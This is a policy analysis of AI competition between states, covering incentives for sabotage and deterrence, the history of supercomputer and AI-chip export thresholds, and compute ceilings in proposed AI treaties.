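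A rival may also prefer to follow. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China's leaders might be content to let American companies make advances first, then steal or copy the results and put them to use sooner. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach important milestones at about the same time, citing the progress of Chinese companies under export controls. Their assumption fits the record so far, but it would fail under the conditions Bostrom had in mind. A seven-month gap is small at the present rate of improvement but could be very large with k = 2.

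### When the weaker side would attack

Pruet and colleagues compare two ways AI capabilities might improve as developers add resources, either gradually or in a jump. They imagine a country that is permanently behind and must decide whether to attack its rival's AI projects or wait. If gains are gradual, the country would lose more by attacking than by falling further behind, but if a jump could give the leader a decisive advantage, waiting might be the worse choice.

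A simple calculation makes the difference clearer. Let q be the chance that waiting will end in a serious defeat, D the harm from that defeat, s the chance that an attack would prevent it, and c the cost of attacking, including retaliation. The weaker side gains by attacking if

s × q × D > c.

Suppose an attack would do the weaker side 10 units of harm and have a 50 percent chance of keeping it from falling behind. If the gains from AI are gradual and falling behind would do only 15 units of harm, an attack would prevent at most 7.5 units on average, so the weaker side should wait even if it is certain to fall behind. If falling behind would mean domination, with 100 units of harm, it should attack once it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 20 percent.

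The answer also depends heavily on the kind of attack. Bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country might leave the attacker 60 units worse off because of retaliation. If the attack worked half the time, it would not be worthwhile even if domination were otherwise certain. Secretly corrupting a training run might leave the attacker only 1 unit worse off, so at the same success rate it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of domination was above 2 percent. A covert attack would probably work less often, which would raise that threshold. Nuclear deterrence can thus prevent open war over AI while leaving a strong temptation to use sabotage. Mueller similarly thinks a large attack on American AI would be easy to trace and fairly easy to deter, but that threats to retaliate against some smaller attacks would not be believable.

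A government also has less reason to attack now if it thinks it has years to respond, but a sudden jump in capability raises the commitment problem described earlier.

### Believing in a cliff

The calculation uses the chance leaders believe in, which may be very different from the real one. If the true chance of domination were 2 percent but a government put it at 25, it would attack in the example above, and its mistake would cause a war or crisis that the technology had not made necessary. Mueller argues that stability depends much more on what decision-makers expect from AI than on how close anyone is to achieving it. Even if Fearon is right that no AI could disarm a nuclear power, a leader may still act on the fear that one could.

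Belief in a cliff can change behaviour even if nobody attacks. A company that expects the winner to take everything has a reason to skip safety tests that would delay it by a month. A government that expects the same may hide its progress, which makes its rival more suspicious. If each side thinks the other believes in a cliff, each may fear an attack and prepare for one, even if neither does.

In Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about the remedy. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period when nobody can tell how capable a rival's AI is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it rewards cutting corners. Openness might reduce false fears, but it is hard to see why a faster race would be more open, since competitors usually become more secretive as the prize gets closer.

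Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what advanced AI will do for it. He admits that the American government can do little about such exaggeration, since AI companies attract investment by making large claims. Anthropic's essay, for example, calls 2026 the likely "breakaway opportunity for American AI". The phrase is meant to persuade officials in Washington, but officials in Beijing can read it too. Playing down a real danger would also be a mistake. Pruet and colleagues warn that uncertainty about AI may be producing a false stability, in which governments put off expensive precautions because no one can prove they are necessary.

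### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that the threat of sabotage could create stability, through a form of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction. They argued that a country that tried to build a superintelligence alone would either succeed and be able to dominate its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals couldn't accept either outcome, so they would sabotage the project first, and no country would try because it would expect this response.

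A rival could carry out the threat in stages, starting with spying, then secretly damaging training runs, and then attacking power supplies or, as a last resort, the data centres themselves. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that AI projects were vulnerable enough for this threat to exist already. They wanted governments to make the situation more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, and by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

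The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear power can retaliate after it is attacked, while a country relying on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, because afterwards it may be unable to. It therefore has to recognize the dangerous moment in advance. In the model with k = 2, the leader is only 22 percent ahead when it is a little over halfway to the point where its capability would become infinite. The country behind would have to decide whether to act on evidence that looks much the same as it would with k = 1.

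Critics also doubt that sabotage would achieve much. American AI companies have many data centres, and a copy of a model fits on a few disks, so an attack might delay them by only weeks. Mueller notes that even if Washington wanted to leave its AI industry vulnerable to reassure China, it would struggle to, because the industry is large and mostly privately owned. Those companies have good commercial reasons to make their systems harder to attack.

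Another objection is that the threat doesn't frighten both sides equally. In a commentary for RAND, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr considered what would happen if each country answered sabotage with sabotage. The country that is losing might welcome the exchange because it would give up less than its rival. The rival would then have to threaten something worse than sabotage to deter it, and the crisis could spread well beyond data centres. The result could also be constant small attacks of uncertain origin instead of deterrence.

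Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics later in 2025 in "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option". They argued that deterrence doesn't require perfect information or exact red lines, and that the alternatives are worse. The first point is a good one, because a developer might hesitate to spend $100 billion on a project if it saw a one-in-three chance of losing it to an attack, even if nobody could say exactly what would provoke one. But the same uncertainty could lead a frightened government to sabotage an ordinary commercial project.

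Much therefore depends on which threshold rivals watch for. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were most concerned about the point at which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves with little human help. That point is easier to recognize than superintelligence, and spies might well learn of it. But as Cunningham and colleagues show, full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a self-sustaining acceleration. A government that waited for full automation might attack a project whose progress was about to slow, or might still be waiting when a partly automated project took a growing lead.

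## How limits on computer exports were set

Governments have been deciding since the 1940s how powerful a computer they can safely let a rival buy. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, a committee to coordinate their efforts to keep militarily useful technology out of communist countries. For decades the committee had little need for a numerical limit on computing power, because almost every computer sold to a communist country required a licence.

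*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) describes how the personal computer ended that policy. By the mid-1980s factories around the world were making millions of small machines, and nobody could track them. In January 1985 the US government lifted export controls on computers such as the IBM PC-XT, so it needed a line between ordinary computers and supercomputers.

Under a 1984 agreement, the United States and Japan jointly controlled exports of the ten or so most powerful computers on the market, which they listed by name. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold of 195 Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second). A machine's Mtops rating depends on how fast its processors could work in ideal conditions, adjusted for the length of the numbers they handle. Officials could calculate it from the hardware specifications without running a program.

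An export limit of this kind is formally a trigger, because the seller can still apply for a licence. If officials refuse nearly every application, it works much like a ceiling.

The two governments raised the limit to 1,500 Mtops in early 1994, after makers of desktop workstations began to be classed as supercomputer companies. When Bill Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee challenged him to lift the controls because the company's workstations now exceeded their limits.

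### The method of 1995

The Commerce and Defense Departments then commissioned the Stanford study by Goodman and colleagues, who had about three months to recommend a new limit and a repeatable way of finding one. They started from three premises: that some important military problems can't be solved well without very powerful computers, that some hostile countries could use the results, and that governments can keep such computers from those countries. A limit has a purpose only if the first two hold, and it also needs the third to be effective.

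Under the third premise, the lowest sensible limit is the power of the best computer that a determined buyer could get anyway. Goodman and colleagues considered a model hard to control if it was small and fairly cheap, if dealers sold it, if thousands were in use, and if owners could upgrade it themselves. In 1994 a Silicon Graphics machine with two processors cost $128,000, and the same model with 18 processors cost $1.2 million. A buyer could import the small version legally and add processors later without telling the maker.

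They assumed that exports of a computer model can no longer be controlled about two years after its launch, when its first owners start reselling it. They also checked the best computers that Russia, China and India had built themselves, but Western workstations had become more powerful than these. They estimated that the uncontrollable level was 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995 and would rise to about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and above 16,000 before the end of the decade.

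The first premise gives the highest sensible limit. The study reviewed about 700 military uses of powerful computers. For a small fraction of them, the engineers named the least powerful machine that would do the job. The study found one group of important uses starting at about 7,000 Mtops and another at about 10,000.

A defensible limit in 1995 therefore lay between roughly 5,000 and 7,000 Mtops. A cautious government could choose the bottom of that range, while one that cared more about exports could choose the top and lose very little, because few military uses fell in between. Goodman and colleagues accepted that if the uncontrollable level rose above what every important military use required, no limit would be defensible and the policy would lose its basis.

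The range tends to narrow over time. Its lower end rises as ordinary computers get faster, and its upper end falls as better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given task needs. Only new and more demanding military uses can widen it again, so the study recommended repeating the analysis every year.

### Detecting a missile at sea

The study included an infrared system to help American ships detect cruise missiles that fly just above the water, such as the Russian Sunburn. Its engineers were developing the software on a computer rated at 8,980 Mtops and expected the finished system to need about 13,000, though they thought about 7,400 might just be enough. The task could be divided among many processors, but a ship has little room or electricity for many linked computers, and a slower machine would produce its answer too late.

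| Year | Uncontrollable level (Mtops) | Could a limit protect a use that needs 7,400? |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | Yes |
| 1996 | 4,800 | Yes |
| 1997 | 7,600 | No |

A limit of 7,000 Mtops could have kept this capability from a rival for about two years. If the system really needed 13,000, the protection could have lasted until nearly the end of the decade. The engineers' guess about the minimum the system needed mattered more than the exact limit.

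Such guesses could be far from what American engineers used. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a mainframe rated at 189 Mtops, but its senior scientists estimated that a machine of 0.8 Mtops would have been just enough. By their estimate, a limit based on the mainframe's rating would have been more than 200 times too high.

Some uses had no clear minimum computing requirement. A global weather forecast with a resolution of 120 kilometres needed about 200 Mtops, while a typical military forecast at 45 kilometres needed more than 10,000. Routine forecasts at 5 kilometres would have needed well over 100,000. A government that wanted to deny a rival useful forecasts had to decide what resolution was useful, much as McNamara had to decide how much damage was unacceptable.

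The traditional reasons for the controls had also weakened. American scientists designed the first nuclear weapons with mechanical calculators, and designers of more advanced weapons depended at least as much on data from nuclear tests as on computers. Code-breakers could split the work of trying every possible key among many ordinary computers. More than two-thirds of the weapons-development applications for which the study had data could run on computers that were uncontrollable by its criteria.

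### A limit that rose a thousandfold

In January 1996 the Clinton administration divided countries into four groups. For a group that included Russia and China, it required a licence to export computers above 7,000 Mtops to civilian buyers, or of 2,000 Mtops or more to military ones. The civilian limit matched the top of the study's range. The military limit was well below the level described in the study as uncontrollable, and officials couldn't explain how they had chosen it, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO).

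The following table gives some of the limits that applied to countries such as Russia and China.

| Date | Limit (Mtops) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 (military buyers), 7,000 (civilian buyers) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Between 1993 and 2002 the limit rose nearly a thousandfold, doubling about every ten months. The number of export licences for computers fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997.

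GAO criticized both halves of the Stanford calculation. It thought Goodman and colleagues had asserted the uncontrollable level without enough evidence. For example, they reported that a model of computer became hard to track once between 200 and several thousand were in use, but they never estimated what better tracking would cost. They had also studied American military uses of computers rather than what Russia or China could do with them. Goodman said the government didn't collect the necessary data. The administration raised the limits without doing its own threat assessment.

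GAO also found that Russia and China couldn't easily buy machines above 2,000 Mtops from foreign companies without restrictions. This is weaker evidence against the study than it appears, because Goodman and colleagues worried mainly about owners reselling or upgrading American machines. Government agencies had no evidence of illegal upgrades when GAO asked, but they were poorly placed to find any because China had not let American officials check computers after delivery. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory did illegally obtain 17 American computers after the 1996 change.

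Congress then required the president to justify each increase by showing that foreign sellers offered similar machines, listing the possible military uses, and assessing the effect on national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found two of these justifications inadequate. It also reported that engineers had linked ordinary computers into clusters with a combined rating of about 70,000 Mtops, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000.

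The justification for the 2002 increase was weaker still. The government told Congress that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors and speeds close to 190,000 Mtops. GAO auditors contacted all ten companies for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was making such a server. The government had relied on information from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase.

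GAO criticized the government both for controlling machines that clusters could replace and for lifting controls on more of them. These complaints are compatible because clusters can replace a single large computer for some jobs but not others. In one test, up to 16 workstations with a combined rating of about 640 Mtops ran a weather model at a quarter of the speed of a single Cray processor rated at 500, because they spent too much time exchanging data over a slow network. Mtops ratings didn't account for that time.

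The US government later replaced Mtops with weighted teraflops. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the official explanation for the limit still didn't fully meet the law's requirements.

An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed supercomputer limits obsolete and suggested indexing them. For example, a government could have set the limit at the power of the 250th-fastest installation in the world, which Goodman and colleagues expected to stay close to the uncontrollable level for a few years. This would keep the limit enforceable, but it couldn't stop buyers from getting enough computing power for a missile detector, because the power a detector needs doesn't rise as other computers improve.

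### Total processing performance

The rules for AI chips use a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It can do twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. A company therefore can't lower a chip's TPP by advertising its speed at a different precision.

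On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration required a licence to sell China any chip that scored at least 4,800 on the measure that later became TPP and could also move data in and out at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of about 5,000 and a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing power as the A100 but a connection speed of 400. It then made the H800, a version of the H100 with the connection speed reduced from 900 to 400. Navies had responded to the Washington treaty's cruiser limit in much the same way, except that they built cruisers up to the maximum, while Nvidia scaled existing chips down to comply.

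| Nvidia chip | TPP (approximate) | Connection speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

The slower connection did slow training somewhat. If a group of H100s spends a fifth of each training step waiting for data from one another, then with H800s the wait would be 2.25 times as long and the whole step would take 25 percent longer. Under the same assumption, replacing A100s with A800s would make the step 10 percent longer. Good engineers can reduce the loss by having the chips calculate while the data is moving.

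In October 2023 the administration dropped the connection speed criterion and controlled any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. It also controlled chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was 5.92 or more. Without the density rule, a company could have split the H100 design into four smaller chips with a TPP of about 3,950 each and sold them to be wired together. Each would have had the same density as the whole chip, about 19, so the new rule covered them.

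A lower tier of the rule began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370. It kept the H100's full connection speed, which the rule no longer limited, and had faster memory than the H100. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for the H20 too, but it changed its mind that summer.

### The H200 rule of 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, carried this out through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. Under the rule, officials review licence applications case by case instead of presuming that they will refuse them.

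A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Nvidia's H200 is well within both limits. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also covers, is just under the TPP limit at about 20,900. The government chose these limits to fit existing chips, whereas Nvidia had previously designed chips to comply with limits already in place.

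The seller still needs a licence, so 4,800 remains the main threshold, and 21,000 is the level at which officials again expect to refuse. The chip must be on sale in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Chinese buyer must also have procedures for screening its own customers. The earlier rules didn't limit quantity, but shipments of a chip to China now can't exceed half the amount sold to American customers. JD Supra reports that the US government takes 25 percent of the sales.

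Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the bureau, argued that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen American technology. But sales also depended on whether China would accept the chip. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, reported on the day of the announcement that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had said China was rejecting it.

The Stanford method is hard to apply to the H200. The lower figure could be the total processing performance (TPP) of the best chip China makes for itself, Huawei's Ascend 910C, which is roughly 12,000. That is below the H200's TPP, though Huawei's limited output matters as much as the chip's speed. The upper figure would have to come from a military use that requires a single chip as powerful as the H200. AI training doesn't require one, because developers use thousands of chips together, and seven H20s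 have slightly more TPP than one H200.

A limit on each chip therefore mostly changes how much a given amount of computing costs. Whether China can train a particular model depends more on how many chips it can buy, which is why IFP assumed large sales when it projected a much smaller American advantage. The cap on shipments restricts that number more directly than the per-chip limit of 21,000, but only as a share of American sales, so the total allowed grows as those sales grow.

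### Unmeasured features

People who follow export controls often conclude that limiting one measure of a chip's performance leads designers to improve others. The H20, for example, has 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but its memory is about a fifth faster. When a large model writes an answer for one user, the chips read the model from memory again for each word or part of a word, so memory bandwidth often determines how fast the answer appears. The H20 was much worse than the H100 for training but could be better for this kind of use.

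The 2026 rule closes that gap by measuring memory bandwidth. Additional metrics would help with chips, but some improvements don't appear in any hardware specification. During the American build-up before the 1991 Gulf War, military communications ran on workstations rated at about 21 and 53 Mtops, and the network couldn't keep up. Engineers improved the software, and by the time the ground attack began, the network was working efficiently on the same hardware.

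The 2022 rule still had some effect, because Nvidia avoided the licence requirement by making the A800 and H800, which were worse for training. If the H800 slowed training by 25 percent, the slowdown would equal about one month of progress at IFP's rate. The rule was flawed because it let buyers keep the H100's full processing power, and engineers could partly recover the lost training speed.

### Cost and delay

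Goodman and colleagues argued that a control can be useful even if it doesn't ultimately stop a rival, because it can force the rival to spend more money, time and effort than its American competitors. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, published in December 2024, gives some idea of that effort. The company trained the model on 2,048 H800s and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, or 15 percent, to manage data movement. The export rule can't explain all of this, because much of the data travelled between servers on a different network, which would have been no faster with H100s.

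Export controls were more expensive for India in the 1980s and 1990s, and the result was less welcome to the United States. The Indian weather bureau installed an American Cray supercomputer in 1986, but the export conditions kept the country's other scientists from using it. India decided to build its own machines from processors that anyone could buy, and in 1992 it introduced the Param 8600. Three years later, one Indian centre still had more than a hundred programmers working on software for such computers, an expense the controls had imposed. But India had also begun supplying Param machines to other countries, including Russia.

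## How ceilings on AI development are chosen and why they go out of date

Export limits control which chips foreign buyers can get, but not what people train on the chips they already own. Laws and treaty proposals on AI development try to restrict that training, usually by counting the compute it uses. The laws so far set triggers. Researchers and campaigners have also proposed ceilings, and the highest proposed ceiling is a thousand times the lowest.

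### Triggers in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 covers "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also required reporting above 10^26 FLOP and, like the other two measures, did not ban larger runs.

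The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that regulators can use training compute as a trigger for a closer look at a model because it is a proxy for capability. A rough proxy is good enough if a mistake only means some extra testing for a company. By the Epoch AI estimates given earlier, GPT-4 is above the European trigger, while Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored much higher, is below it. Grok 4 is above California's trigger, while GPT-5, which scored slightly higher, is below it. If these triggers had been ceilings, each would have banned the weaker model in its pair and allowed the stronger one.

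Biden's order also required reports on data centres that could reach 10^20 FLOP/s and had connections of 100 gigabits per second. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* warned that developers might avoid such rules by spreading training over several sites with slower connections. Spreading training this way has since become more practical. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites Google DeepMind research that cut the bandwidth needed for distributed training about a hundredfold.

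### Proposed ceilings

The lowest ceiling comes from a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who think that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored building.

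The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP in *How to not build AGI*, part of *Keep the Future Human*. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the same ceiling for *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues.

They also list a strict ceiling of 10^25 FLOP for Al Ramiah's paper, which doesn't set one. It mentions 10^25 as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite for an "initial ceiling" that triggers more scrutiny when a developer crosses it. Raymond Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so he may have had 10^25 in mind, but Al Ramiah's paper leaves the number open.

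| Proposal | Ceiling on total compute | Limit on hardware or speed | Where approval, licensing or reporting begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of existing models) | 16 H100s outside monitored sites, about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None set; 10^25 FLOP cited | None set; 10^20 FLOP/s cited | Left open |
| Miotti and colleagues, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s |
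| Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s |

These numbers don't all measure the same thing. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre's ceiling applies to all the computation behind a model's output, including data preparation, fine-tuning and running the model. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^26 FLOP training a large model, uses it to write practice answers, and trains a small model on those answers with 10^23 FLOP. Most rules would count 10^23 FLOP for the small model, but Aguirre's would count more than 5 × 10^26 because the large model's training contributed to the answers.

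The speed limits also differ. Aguirre's 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, restricts how fast a finished model can run. If Miotti's 10^19 FLOP/s applies to training clusters, it is stricter than the accompanying ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. A cluster at that speed would need more than three years to reach the ceiling, and a six-month run would reach about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

### What the numbers rest on

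MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI would need, since scaling laws don't predict dangerous abilities. It therefore chose a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, less than was used to train the leading models of 2025, which it thought were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. A training run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars.

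So the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is set a margin below current models. MIRI calls the ceiling a gamble that this won't be enough for superintelligence with the algorithms available when the treaty begins. Ease of enforcement played little part in the choice. It would have favoured a higher ceiling, because inspectors can find 100,000 chips working on one model much more easily than 1,000.

Enforcement influenced the limit of 16 chips. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own one, and Scher and colleagues expected smaller clusters to be even harder to find. Under favourable assumptions, 16 H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10^24.

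There is precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. The Washington treaty made navies scrap battleships. Scher and colleagues also point to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons to hinder work on larger warheads.

Aguirre's proposed ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is twice the estimate for Grok 4, so it would have allowed every model in the earlier comparison. He argues that compute is an imperfect measure of risk but one that officials can verify, and he treats the number as a starting point. Keep the Future Human concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent dangerous human-level AI unless it is quite low. He relies on strict legal liability and licensing to deal with such systems, and on the ceiling to stop a runaway to superintelligence. This plan assumes that superintelligence would take more than 10^27 FLOP.

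Miotti's plan also combines a high ceiling with licensing from 10^25 FLOP, so officials would review large models long before any reached the ceiling. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* describes a treaty he had earlier helped draft, whose main provision was a global cap. The 10^25 figure in Al Ramiah's paper is based on regulatory precedent. One reader told MIRI that the European and Californian figures reflected political feasibility more than safety analysis, and the MIRI researcher who replied agreed.

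### Why careful authors differ a thousandfold

Suppose someone thinks the danger level lies between 10^25 and 10^31 FLOP, with each tenfold step equally likely. A ceiling of 10^27 then has a one-in-three chance of being too high, and a ceiling of 10^24 has none. Someone else who is confident that the danger starts above 10^27 would think the lower ceiling gives up benefits without adding safety. No experiment so far can show which of them is right.

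The proposals also differ in how much they rely on their ceilings. A ceiling can be high if licensing will catch the dangerous models it allows. The draft treaty relies much more on its ceiling, and its drafters think a single mistake could be irreversible, so they are willing to give up a lot to avoid a risk they can't estimate well. People who agreed on all the technical facts could still choose very different ceilings if they disagreed about how bad a mistake would be.

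### A fixed limit allows more each year

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor g each year, then after t years a run of C FLOP achieves what would have taken

C × g^t

FLOP at the start. To hold capability still, the ceiling would have to fall to C / g^t.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that efficiency grows about threefold a year. MIRI says newer data point to a much faster rate, and Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of tenfold. The table compares threefold and sixfold annual growth for a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

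| Years | What 10^24 FLOP is worth (threefold) | Ceiling that holds capability still (threefold) | What 10^24 FLOP is worth (sixfold) | Ceiling that holds capability still (sixfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 7.8 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^20 |

The proposed ceilings of 10^24 and 10^27 differ by a factor of a thousand, which is equivalent to a few years of research. At the threefold rate, an unchanged ceiling of 10^24 would, after a little over six years, allow what a ceiling of 10^27 allowed at the start. At the sixfold rate, this would take less than four years.

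If the ceiling were divided by six each year to keep up with progress, it would fall below the treaty's own monitoring level of 10^22 FLOP after about two and a half years. After five years, one H100 could complete the largest permitted run in a day and a half.

The ceiling would start to go out of date before the treaty began. MIRI imagines the treaty taking effect one or two years after it is proposed. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, after one year 10^24 FLOP would be enough to match DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10^24.

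Progress is also less smooth than the formula implies. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress. An annual review could miss such a jump for months. The formula also assumes that a new method helps small training runs as much as large ones, which isn't always true.

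### Whether a cap would slow the search for better algorithms

Researchers need computing power to test new ideas, so a ceiling might slow the growth in efficiency. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI treaty, examined how much they had needed in the past. He listed 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used in the first stage of training. From the original papers, he estimated the total FLOP of the experiments behind each one and the speed of the hardware.

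If a rule had limited every project to the compute that OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2, about half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible. A limit of eight H100s would have had much the same effect. Nine of the innovations took almost no computation, because they were mostly faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/25,000 of the proposed ceiling.

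Barnett also found that doubling a cap would have a fairly small effect, because the innovations needed such different amounts of compute. If 27 innovations were spread evenly over six powers of ten, or about 20 doublings, doubling the cap would allow only one or two more, and halving it would block only one or two. A small change in the limit therefore matters little to research, although it could decide whether a particular training run is legal.

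Limits on total compute and limits on hardware restrict different kinds of research. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading a large model over many chips, took almost no FLOP but used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. A ceiling on total compute would not have restricted this work, but the 16-chip limit would have required its developers to use a monitored site. FlashAttention speeds up a central step in the transformer. Its developers used the equivalent of fewer than three H100s and well under 10^22 FLOP, so they could have done the work without approval under either limit.

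The estimates could be wrong in either direction. They leave out failed experiments and most later tests on large models, so the real projects probably used more compute. But researchers under a cap would have used compute more sparingly. The compute used to develop innovations has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett calculates that if this continues, a typical innovation in 2028, excluding those that need almost no compute, will take about 10^24 FLOP. A cap at that level might then slow research more than it would have in the past. The study covers only published methods for the first stage of training, so it can't show how a cap would affect reinforcement learning.

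Scher and colleagues conclude that a ceiling has to come with a ban on research into more capable general AI. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only approved methods, and governments would check on researchers through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The ban would be much harder to verify than a count of chips, since a new algorithm may fit on a few pages, but if it worked, the ceiling could stay where it was.

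### Gains that a training limit misses

Developers can improve a finished model with relatively little further training. The draft treaty limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, because their owners could otherwise keep improving models that are already far above the ceiling. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, this limit is 0.02 percent of the original training compute.

Even so, training runs that use much less computing power than that can matter. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word). Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 800,000 answers from a better model, each 5,000 tokens long, would therefore take about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a sixtieth of the level at which monitoring begins. In DeepSeek's experiment, described earlier, training on the same number of examples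 tripled a small model's score on a mathematics test.

A limit on training compute also doesn't account for people running a model for longer or making more copies of it. *Beyond the threshold*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the European trigger has this flaw, because a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP may become risky if it uses a lot of computation to answer.

Aguirre's speed limit does cover running models, but it is very loose. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce each token. A million connected copies, each producing 50 tokens a second, would use 10^19 FLOP/s, only a tenth of the limit. The limit would therefore allow a system with the output of a large city's workforce, though it would stop one with the output of a very large country's.

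### Other things to limit

Governments could limit something other than training compute, but each alternative has its own gaps.

| What the rule limits | Increases it catches | Increases it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Larger training runs | Better algorithms, distillation, more copies |
| Measured capability | Any gain that shows up in tests, whatever caused it | Abilities that nobody tests for |
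| Perplexity | More compute, better data and better algorithms in the first stage of training | Reinforcement learning, tools, repeated attempts |
| Time between generations | Rapid succession of AI-built models | The size of each step |
| Chip production | Growth in total computing power | Better use of existing chips |

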